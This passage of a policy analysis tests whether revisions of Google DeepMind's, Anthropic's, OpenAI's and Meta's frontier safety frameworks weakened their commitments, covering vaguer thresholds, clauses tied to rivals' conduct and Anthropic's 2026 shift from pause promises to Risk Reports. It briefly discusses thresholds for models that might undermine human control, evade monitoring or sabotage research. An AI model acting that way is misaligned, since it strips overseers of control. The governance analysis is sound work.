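| 2020 to 2025 | 10.7 | 1.9 times |
| The previous year | 14 | 1.4 times |

Then the outsider has to decide whether 1.4 or 2.0 counts as "substantially accelerating", and the framework doesn't settle that. The outsider could judge the extreme cases, such as no speedup or a twentyfold one, but the company decides everything in between. A moving baseline can also hide a gradual change. If the rate of progress rose by 25% every year, it would more than double by the fourth year, but a comparison with the previous year would only ever show a 25% increase.

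Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and also that some parts of the work are becoming automated. The first finding may well be right, but the framework has no figure to check "significant" against.

Version 3.0 also changed the threshold so that a model crosses it only if it has already accelerated AI development, where previously it was enough that it "can" do so. The stronger safeguards may therefore not be required until the acceleration is under way. Google DeepMind still sets an earlier alert threshold, which reduces the problem. It also reasons that no other group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of what a model can do. This reasoning works for a model already in wide use at the company, but less well for one it has just finished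 training.

### When a vaguer threshold is weaker

One way to test whether vaguer wording reduces protection is to check whether any model that clearly crossed the old threshold only arguably crosses the new one. If so, the new threshold is weaker, because the developer could decline to act on that model without contradicting its own framework. If a model clearly fell short of the old threshold and arguably crosses the new one, the change can only add protection.

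By this rule, the lower AI research threshold became weaker, because a doubling is no longer enough to cross it. The cyber thresholds also became weaker. A model that could cheaply automate attacks on poorly defended organisations crossed one of the two old thresholds, but the single new threshold covers only "high impact" attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale".

The wording of the weapons threshold became just as vague, but this change probably didn't reduce protection. Version 2.0 required a "substantial increase" in a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 requires "uplift" for low to medium resourced actors that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Nearly every model that met the first description would also meet the second, which covers more people and appears to require less help. The exception would be a model that helps with an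 attack outside Google DeepMind's "reference scenarios", which the framework doesn't list. Stelling and colleagues correctly count the rewording as a loss of precision.

Google DeepMind could also interpret its vaguer thresholds strictly, though nothing in version 3.0 requires it to. If it decided that a 1.5-fold acceleration was already substantial, for example, its practice would be more cautious than expected under the old figure.

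### The defence that figures mislead

There are serious arguments for dropping the figure. There is no agreed index of AI progress like the one in the example, and a ratio of two uncertain estimates is more uncertain than either. If each rate could be off by 20%, a measured doubling might be anything from 1.3 (16 ÷ 12) to 3 (24 ÷ 8). A company could also pick the measure that put it at 1.9 and declare itself below the threshold. A precise figure may suggest that someone has worked out where the danger begins, but Google DeepMind went from 3X to 2x in under nine months without publishing a derivation of either. Anthropic's 50% boundary for autonomy tasks had a similar weakness.

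Google DeepMind acknowledges in version 3.0 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the changes may have come from discovering that the earlier commitments were badly calibrated.

But Google DeepMind did not use this defence for the AI research threshold. When it announced version 3.0, it said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the most critical threats (Google DeepMind, 2025). As Zhu observes, that is hard to reconcile with removing the figure. By Zhu's count, the announcement did not mention 13 of the revision's 32 material changes, even in general terms.

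This defence is weaker than it seems, because uncertainty is a good reason to present a figure tentatively but a poor reason to omit it. The "e.g." before "2x" already marked the figure as an example, not an exact boundary. If measurement was the problem, Google DeepMind could have named the measure it uses or given a range. Even a rough figure lets outsiders make their own estimates and dispute the company's. It also makes later changes visible, because anyone can see that a move from 2x to 4x is a weakening, whereas a company can reinterpret "substantially" without publishing a new version.

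### Version 3.1: lower thresholds and better security

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the critical levels and cover risks of "significant but not severe" harm. Google DeepMind gave no figures for either term, though an attack that killed dozens of people might count as significant and one that killed thousands as severe.

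When a model reaches a tracked level, the company assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and the governance function must accept that risk before any external release. A critical level also requires a safety case and comes with a recommended level of security. There are two tracked levels so far:

- The CBRN level covers the same low to medium resourced actors as the critical threshold, but attacks on a smaller scale.
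- The Stealth and Situational Awareness level covers models that might significantly undermine human control if nobody took extra precautions.

The second level repeats, almost word for word, the first of the two levels that version 3.0 had called illustrative, with no obligations attached. Google DeepMind now commits to periodically assessing any model that reaches this level, including the risks of using it inside the company, and to adding safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It is odd, however, to classify a model that might undermine human control under less-than-severe harm.

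The revision also raised the recommended security for the critical CBRN, cyber and manipulation levels from 2 to "2+". The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its own standard by excluding threats from employees with access to the weights.

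Google DeepMind made a smaller improvement in version 3.1. Version 3.0 listed the conditions under which the company would accept the risk of a model past a critical level, and introduced them with "if, for example". Version 3.1 introduces them with just "if", so they are no longer only examples. They still leave room for judgment, since the company may decide that security below the recommended level is adequate.

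The losses are minor by comparison:

- Google DeepMind promised in version 3.0 to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises to review it.
- The second level for undermining human control, at which monitoring no longer works, has gone. It was illustrative and its listed mitigation was future research.
- A release to a few trusted testers may skip the capability assessment, provided the governance function would accept the risk even if the model had crossed a threshold.
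- If a model sets off an alert but seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. Version 3.0 had suggested additional tests in that situation.

None of the six entries in the changelog for version 3.1 describes a loss. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, classifies three of the six as editorial, including the description of internal governance. That description is one paragraph and names no council or officer, so it does not restore what version 3.0 removed. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly concludes that the update improves the framework overall but the governance section is thin and external accountability remains limited.

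### How the three revisions fare

These verdicts use the previous version as the baseline and do not yet excuse any losses.

| Revision | Line-by-line test | Balance test | Core test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Fails | Probably passes | Fails |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | Fails | Too close to call | Fails |
| 3.0 to 3.1 | Fails narrowly | Passes | Passes on most readings |

Version 2.0 fails the core test because it dropped its thresholds for autonomy and for expert weapon makers. It probably passes the balance test, since matching security to thresholds and requiring safety cases gave the framework much of the if-then structure it had lacked. A reader who thinks self-replicating models are the main danger could reasonably disagree.

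Version 3.0 fails the core test on the cyber and AI research thresholds. Even if the argument about precision is rejected, the change from "can" to "has been used" and the loss of the threshold for automated attacks on weak targets still count against it. On the balance test, there are 17 losses and 15 gains by Zhu's counts, so the revision passes if the average gain is worth about 13% more than the average loss. Extending the release rule to all external deployments could be enough by itself to make up that difference. If gains on one danger aren't allowed to offset losses on another, the revision fails, because the new manipulation threshold doesn't address cyberattacks.

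Version 3.1 comes as close to passing as any revision so far. It left every critical threshold unchanged and raised the security attached to three of them. It fails the core test only if deleting an illustrative level counts as dropping a threshold. Zhu coded 6 commitments as weakened and 10 as strengthened, the lowest share of weakenings among the revisions that Zhu traced and whose developers published an account of them. Zhu also counted 11 additions. The version would fail the balance test only if the average loss mattered more than three and a half times as much as the average gain. It clearly fails only the line-by-line test, which counts losses as small as the change from updating the framework every year to reviewing it.

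Version 3.1 also fails the core test when each commitment is compared with its strongest earlier form. It did not restore the autonomy threshold, the second cyber threshold or a figure for AI research.

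## Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several frameworks contain a rival clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards, or judge its own risk more leniently, because of how a competitor behaves. The verdicts so far don't account for these clauses. Adding one doesn't immediately change the developer's safeguards, but it allows the developer to lower them later without revising the framework.

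A latent weakening is a change to a framework's text that permits less protection in some future situation. It becomes an actual weakening if that situation arises and the developer lowers its safeguards. Whoever designs a non-regression test therefore has to decide whether such a permission counts as a regression before anyone has used it.

### What the clauses permit

| Framework | What a rival must do | What the developer may then relax | Conditions | Origin |
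|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so endanger the world | The safeguards a threshold requires | Acknowledge the overall risk; press for US regulation | Revision, 2024 |
| OpenAI 2 | Develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | The safeguards in that area | Three, including staying ahead of the rival | Revision, 2025 |
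| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Not adopt similar protocols | Its adoption of the framework's protocols | None | Revision, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Offer a similarly capable model with weaker protection | Its safeguards against misuse and theft | Internal approval for external release | Revision, 2025 |
| Meta 1.1 | Possibly, offer a model that enables the same threat | The finding that its model crosses a threshold | None | First version |

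Anthropic's clause reversed an earlier position. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic said that a model might move down a safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. It refused to count other companies' language models as a reason, to avoid a "race to the bottom". This exclusion was sensible, because better vaccines make a biological weapon less dangerous, while a reckless competitor adds to the total danger even though Anthropic's share of it looks smaller.

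In a footnote to version 2.0, however, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival behaved recklessly enough, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. The changelog does not mention this reversal. Anthropic later added an appendix about competitors in version 3.0.

OpenAI attached the strictest conditions to its clause. It must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has acted this way. It may then adjust its safeguards only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and if OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, stays "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim. OpenAI lists the clause in its changelog, but as a way to "clarify" its focus on marginal risk.

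Another passage in the same framework has none of these conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The group could arguably accept weaker safeguards because of that risk, without OpenAI announcing it or keeping its safeguards stronger than its rivals'.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had no clause that depended on what rivals do. Version 2.0 added the broadest of these clauses, saying that Google DeepMind's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 3.0 omits that sentence but makes comparison with rivals part of the ordinary assessment of misuse. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk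 added by our release is likely low". Google DeepMind can also accept less than the recommended security if its own measures "match or exceed" those protecting similar models.

Google DeepMind also made a smaller change to its examples of when it might adjust its recommended security levels. In version 2.0, one example was a model no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. That exception is reasonable, because a clean record is some evidence that the ability is less dangerous than people feared. In version 3.0, the other models only need to have weaker security. Version 3.1 keeps the comparisons with rivals and extends the "match or exceed" wording to its new tracked level for models that might undermine human control.

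Meta's threshold includes the comparison with rivals, since it depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, asked whether a model still uniquely enables a threat if another model would enable it too. If it doesn't, a competitor's release could put Meta's model back below the threshold even though the model hasn't changed. The other three developers compare a model's help with weapons to a fixed baseline, so a rival's release can soften their response but can't change the finding that a model is dangerous.

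Meta's wording, however weak, was there from the first version, so it cannot be a regression. Its replacement in 2026 is an improvement, because Meta now asks in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat, and a model can do so even if other models would contribute as much. Meta still compares each model with a "reference class" that includes other companies' models, but it uses the comparison to anticipate risks and plan assessments, which does not by itself permit weaker safeguards.

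### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a world that already contains other models. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a weapon, and only developer A's model can give it. If A's safeguards stop 80% of them, 200 people get help. Safeguards that stop 90% would reduce that to 100.

Now developer B releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half of these people, and everyone tries both models. If a person's success with one model is unrelated to their success with the other, 550 people get help when A stops 90% (1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5)), and 600 when A stops 80%. A's stricter safeguards now keep only 50 more people from getting help.

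In general, the number of cases that A's extra strictness prevents is:

number of people × increase in A's blocking rate × B's blocking rate

If B blocks nobody, A's safeguards prevent nothing. The same is true if, whether A's safeguards are strict or lenient, everyone skilled enough to get past them can also get past B's.

Strict safeguards also turn away some legitimate researchers, who may move to B. A then loses customers to a less careful company, while dangerous users find what they want anyway. Google DeepMind argues similarly that its security recommendations are of "limited social utility" unless the entire frontier AI field applies them.

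The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes thresholds that also measure a model's own contribution. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the "uniquely enable" approach and warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people would use a system after release. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Forum suggests levels proportional to how useful a model is to someone pursuing a harmful outcome. If thresholds should measure a model's contribution, it seems odd to ignore an equally useful model that anyone can already download.

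I find this argument convincing only for a narrow set of cases.

A clause that depends on what rivals do works best where a rival's model has almost no safeguards and one model can substitute for another. Two models that might escape human control are not substitutes, because the second adds a danger of its own. Google DeepMind seems to accept this, since it does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors for releasing models that accelerate AI research.

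Marginal reasoning can also leave nobody responsible. If neither A nor B blocks anyone, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, because all 1,000 people would use the other's. Yet if both withdrew, none of them would get help.

If A relaxes its security, the harm can also outlast B's lapse. B may repair its safeguards next month, or a government may force it to, but if thieves have already copied A's weights because of the weaker security, A cannot get them back.

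### How two clauses can lower each other's safeguards

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could enable "collective weakening of standards over time". This can happen even when two developers each intend to stay ahead of the other.

Suppose developers A and B each block 90% of dangerous requests. Each has a clause like OpenAI's, which lets it lower its safeguards if its rival's are weaker, provided it stays 2 percentage points above the rival. If each knows the other's true blocking rate, neither can lower its safeguards. But suppose each underestimates the other's rate by 5 points, perhaps because successful attacks become public while blocked ones do not.

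| Move | What the developer believes | A blocks | B blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 90% | 90% |
| A lowers its safeguards | B blocks 85% | 87% | 90% |
| B lowers its safeguards | A blocks 82% | 87% | 84% |
| A lowers its safeguards | B blocks 79% | 81% | 84% |
| B lowers its safeguards | A blocks 76% | 81% | 78% |

Each move puts a developer 3 points below its rival's true level (the 5-point error minus the 2-point margin). If 1,000 people try both models, as before, the number who get help rises from 190 to about 368. Neither developer has revised its framework, and at every move each believed it was more protective than the other.

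The example needs several assumptions:

- Both developers relax their safeguards as far as the clause allows, although the real clauses say only that they "could" or "might".
- An apparent gap of 5 points is enough to trigger the clause.
- Each developer's error is larger than its required margin.
- Neither strengthens its safeguards again when it learns the truth.
- No law sets a minimum.

OpenAI's conditions make some of these problems less likely. Requiring rigorous confirmation should reduce the errors, and the requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk could stop the slide, provided OpenAI measures the increase from the starting point and not from the latest move. Anthropic's footnote and Google DeepMind's rule for releases set no minimum relative to the rival, so under those clauses the slide could happen without a mistake.

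Even without errors, a clause like OpenAI's lets a careful developer lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless rival's. If developer B blocked only 50% of requests, developer A could lower its own rate to 52%, but no further.

### When the test should count the loss

When a developer adds a clause that lets it do less if a competitor is reckless, the test should count the clause as a weakening even if the developer has not yet used it. The commitment previously covered that situation in full, and the clause reduces what the developer must do in it. Counting the clause only once the developer uses it would not work, because using it doesn't change the text and so leaves no revision to test.

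A clause that depends on what rivals do can let a developer relax its commitments without revising its framework. The developer could always have revised the framework instead, so the clause arguably gives it no new power, but a revision produces a new text that outsiders can compare with the old one.

This reply is stronger for Anthropic, which attached its footnote to the rule that policy changes require board approval and a changelog entry. If Anthropic meant that it would lower its safeguards only through that process, the footnote mostly gave notice of a possible revision, and the latent loss is small. The wording does not make clear whether Anthropic meant this.

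In a balance test, an unused clause should count for less than an immediate cut. As with late changes, a reader can weight the loss by its likelihood. If a clause lets a score fall from 9 to 5 and has a 25% chance of being used before the next revision, it counts as a one-point loss. That chance depends partly on other frameworks, since one developer's use of its clause may trigger another's.

The four revisions that introduced these clauses fail the line-by-line and core tests for other reasons. The clauses matter most for Google DeepMind's version 2.0, which probably passed the balance test. Its gains are worth less if the company may abandon the protocols when others don't adopt similar ones, and a reader who thought that likely could reasonably conclude that the revision fails. Version 3.0 removed the sentence about adoption by others, which partly offsets its new comparisons with rivals,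 but its gains and losses are still too close to say whether it passes the balance test.

### Looking for a clause in use

Neither Anthropic, in the changelogs for its 2025 revisions, nor Google DeepMind, in its changelog for version 3.1, reported using a rival clause. Anthropic explained the weaker commitments in its 2025 revisions by citing how dangerous capabilities develop and the limited threat from insiders, not a competitor's conduct. OpenAI had not published a later version of its framework by September 2026, but its clause would require it to publicly acknowledge using the clause even without a new version.

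How much this silence proves depends on the clause. To use its clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, which outsiders would probably have noticed. Google DeepMind doesn't have to announce that a rival's weak safeguards helped one of its own models pass internal review, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that its advisory group weighed the baseline risk from other deployments. Either company could therefore rely on its clause without the public knowing.

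## Firm limits exchanged for disclosure: Anthropic's revisions of 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required strong safeguards by default but allowed the company to lower them if a competitor was reckless. As Williams and Freund point out, version 3.0 reversed this in February 2026. Anthropic now commits to weaker safeguards by default and promises stronger ones only if its competitors do more or it has a clear lead. In return, it committed to publishing much more detailed accounts of the risks its models pose.

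People disagree about whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise to stop, and about whether publishing risks can replace a firm limit. The balance test depends on the answers to both questions, but the line-by-line and core tests don't.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

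| What a model can do | What Anthropic will do whatever others do | What it recommends to every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND level 4 security |
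| Sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test its models' alignment, and publish reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models' own goals |

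For known weapons, Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations, and it expects to meet its own recommendation. The two differ for new weapons and automated research. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Williams and Freund equate that standard with RAND level 4, which protects model weights against theft by states. That standard now appears only among the recommendations, so it no longer binds Anthropic.

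Version 3.0 also drops the public commitment, still present in version 2.2, not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It removes the duties to pause training and, as a last resort, delete a model's weights. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

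### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In Appendix A, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in practice means one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The table compares these situations with three in which the promise has lapsed. In each, Anthropic lacks the safeguards that version 2.2 called for.

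| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Pause | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Pause | Delay until it matches those competitors |
| One competitor with such a model is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic uses its exception | No promise to delay |
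| Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are | Pause | No promise to delay |
| The model helps create new biological weapons but is not "highly capable" | Pause | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's collective action argument concerns careless competitors. The last two rows show the larger loss, because the old exception did not cover those cases.

Uncertainty about competitors may be the norm. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, even what their models can do. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy, though the post gives his personal views. He regards Appendix A as a signal of intentions, with fairly small benefits and drawbacks.

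The appendix also contains a new promise covering all models. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

### Risk Reports, outside review and the Roadmap

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models. The report must also cover internal models that pose significant additional risks, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, its test results and safeguards, and the remaining risk. It must also say whether it believes the benefits justify that risk.

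The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on how much risk competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to press for regulation. This is an improvement on the old exception, which appeared only in a footnote.

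Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer then sees a nearly complete version and publishes an assessment. A report on a slightly less capable model needs no review, even if it is redacted just as heavily. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, none of its models required outside reviews, but the company was already piloting them.

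Karnofsky defends the late trigger on practical grounds. He says Anthropic would struggle to answer a reviewer's unfair criticisms in public because the evidence would be confidential. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, partly because Anthropic's employees could be major donors to the nonprofits best suited to the work. He concedes that the trigger should ideally come somewhat earlier.

The third new instrument is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to make Anthropic's own search for ways around its safeguards more effective than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments". It may change them, but will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it failed to reach it.

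Version 2.2 already required Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, with public summaries. The new instruments add coverage of internal models, an overall judgement of risk and a regular schedule.

### What the announcement left out

Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. A reader of its announcement could identify 28 of the changes. For another 31, Anthropic named the kind of commitment but not what happened to it. It did not identify the remaining 27 at all.

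One of those 27 was the removal of the list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had moved cyberattacks to that list in version 2.0, so the policy now has no commitment specific to them. Williams and Freund note that radiological and nuclear weapons also disappeared, and that Anthropic gave no explanation. They suggest Anthropic may have come to think these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

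Anthropic also stopped promising to develop plans for auditing its security program, including testing by independent experts. Its Frontier Compliance Framework still says the company has its security controls independently reviewed, but the announcement did not connect the two documents.

The loss of the compute trigger is harder to classify. Anthropic announced the new reporting schedule but did not say that it had dropped the requirement to reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute, so Zhu codes the change as partly announced.

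The old trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, made little difference at an ordinary pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. At the normal pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the old six-month limit between assessments would come first. At the doubled pace, it takes less than four months, while Risk Reports can still be six months apart. The old trigger would therefore have mattered most during the kind of acceleration that Anthropic's research threshold is meant to detect.

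Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model belongs in a Risk Report. These duties partly replace the trigger, but they depend on the company's judgement of what is significant.

### The case for giving up the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
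- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND describes its top level of security, level 5, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

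Karnofsky's stronger argument is that a promise can do harm before anyone breaks it. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the top thresholds for weapons and AI research within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights against states by then unless the company stopped, possibly for years, or slowed down about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

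When a company judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold, stricter consequences for the company can make its judgements more lenient. One remedy is to soften the consequences. Anthropic could instead have kept the limit and let an outsider make the judgement.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. Since they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, they would rather it openly drop the commitment than keep one it would not follow. Their main worry about the rest of the industry is that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could now drop their own promises without adopting Risk Reports or a Roadmap. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing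 for its Roadmap goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability.

### The people who relied on it

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it was better to announce the retreat than to break the promise quietly later. He adds that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause senselessly just because it once said it would. He objects that people acted on the earlier promise, and that a company that takes back its promise should lose trust.

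He reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Hubinger maintains that he was describing what the limits were, and did not say they would never change.

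Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, goes further and accepts that much of the first version and many employees' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He also says the policy played some part in recruiting people concerned about safety.

The timing strengthens this complaint. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas recalls staff discussing something like it a month earlier. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2 with the promise intact. Its board approved version 3.0 only shortly before publication, so the company had not secretly decided on the change by then. But outsiders who relied on the 2025 versions didn't know that the person working on the policy wanted to remove its central promise.

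### Can disclosure replace a limit?

The old limit had some value even though Anthropic never paused. Karnofsky believes the policy led the company to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) than it otherwise would have. He and Mowshowitz disagree about why it worked. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from a publicly declared goal that leaders supported, and that an achievable goal motivates people better than an impossible one. Mowshowitz doubts that goals will lead the company to invest enough in precautions once it no longer has to stop if it misses them.

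Karnofsky's explanation will look more plausible if Anthropic meets, on time, Roadmap goals that require substantial resources, and Mowshowitz's will look more plausible if Anthropic keeps postponing or lowering them.

Some evidence already suggests that disclosure affects smaller decisions. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, staff considering changes to them often pointed out that the company would have to explain those changes in the next update. Karnofsky found that this discouraged changes that would increase risk, without ruling them out.

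A report is a weaker check than a firm limit on the largest decision, whether to go ahead with a model that Anthropic considers dangerous. Disclosing the danger reduces it only if someone acts on the disclosure. Anthropic gave up its limit partly because tests are ambiguous and governments respond slowly, and both problems also make a Risk Report less effective. Chris Painter of METR, in a *Time* interview quoted by Mowshowitz, likes the emphasis on transparency but fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

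Disclosure could still work through employees, the trustees, customers or a later government. But it complements a limit and is a poor substitute for one in situations where the limit would have applied.

### Whether a doubtful promise counts

Under the line-by-line and core tests, version 3.0 cannot be defended on the grounds that Anthropic was never going to pause, because those tests compare what the texts require. A balance test could give a promise less weight if the developer was unlikely to keep it. But then the less trustworthy a developer was, the less it would lose by deleting its promises, and a developer that nobody believed could delete all of them and still pass.

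Any discount applied to the old promises should also apply to the new ones. If Anthropic were equally likely to keep both sets, the discount would cancel out. But there is good reason to think it is more likely to keep the new ones, since publishing a report is far easier than pausing.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that Anthropic publishes a candid report when a model is too dangerous, and a smaller chance that the report leads to protection as strong as a pause. Multiplying the two gives the break-even point, which is how likely an actual pause under the old promise must be for that promise to be worth as much as the new reports.

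| Chance that a candid report leads to equal protection | Break-even chance that Anthropic would have paused |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 27% |

A reader who thinks reports work 10% of the time should therefore prefer the old promise if the chance of a pause was above 9%. This comparison omits the pressure the promise exerted in the meantime, which favours the old promise. It also omits the delays that Appendix A still requires, which favour the new text.

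The baseline should include the exceptions in the old text, because they were part of what Anthropic promised. Williams and Freund note that even version 1.0 had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 broadened it. The fair baseline is therefore a promise to pause with an exception for reckless competitors. Doubts about whether Anthropic would have kept that promise should be reported with the verdict, so that readers can weigh them, rather than built into the baseline.

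### Versions 3.1 to 3.4: the AI research threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The most important changes concern the threshold for automated AI research, because that threshold also defines a "highly capable" model. Raising it postpones the point at which outside review becomes compulsory and the promises to delay take effect.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
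|---|---|
| 2.2 | Lower threshold: doing an entry-level researcher's whole job. Upper threshold: dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0 | Being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| 3.1 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost; or a doubling of the pace expected without AI's help, if automation is a plausible cause |
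| 3.4 | The same replacement; or a doubling of both that pace and the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much |

Version 3.0 was weaker than 2.2 because it dropped the lower threshold, along with that threshold's requirements for security and a written case about the model's goals.

The changes in version 3.1 were mixed. It added a second way to cross the threshold, but it also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with an estimate of what the rate would have been without AI, which could be higher or lower.

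Version 3.4 was weaker again. Suppose an index of AI progress never rose by more than 10 points a year over a sustained period before AI systems contributed much to research. Growth in computing power then slows, and the index rises by 13 points a year with AI's help but would rise by only 6 without it. Version 3.1 requires double the rate without AI's help, or 12 points, so the model crosses the threshold if the trend could lead to further acceleration. Version 3.4 requires double the earlier maximum, or 20 points, so the model does not cross it. Anthropic also changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead".

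Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defends this result on the grounds that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that the overall trend may continue unchanged if AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. The definition of self-improvement is reasonable, but it is a questionable trigger for outside review, because in the example AI accounts for more than half of all progress and the company depends heavily on systems that could mislead it. The company would still have to report on those systems' potential for sabotage, but the threshold would not require an outside check of the report.

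### New weapons and smaller changes

In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. A model now meets it if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic also lowered how destructive the weapon must be, from far worse than COVID-19 to about as destructive.

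Neither threshold is stricter in every case:

- A model that replaces the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 crosses only the new threshold.
- A model that greatly speeds up a team which already has such a specialist, and is working on something far worse, clearly crossed the old threshold but may not cross the new one.

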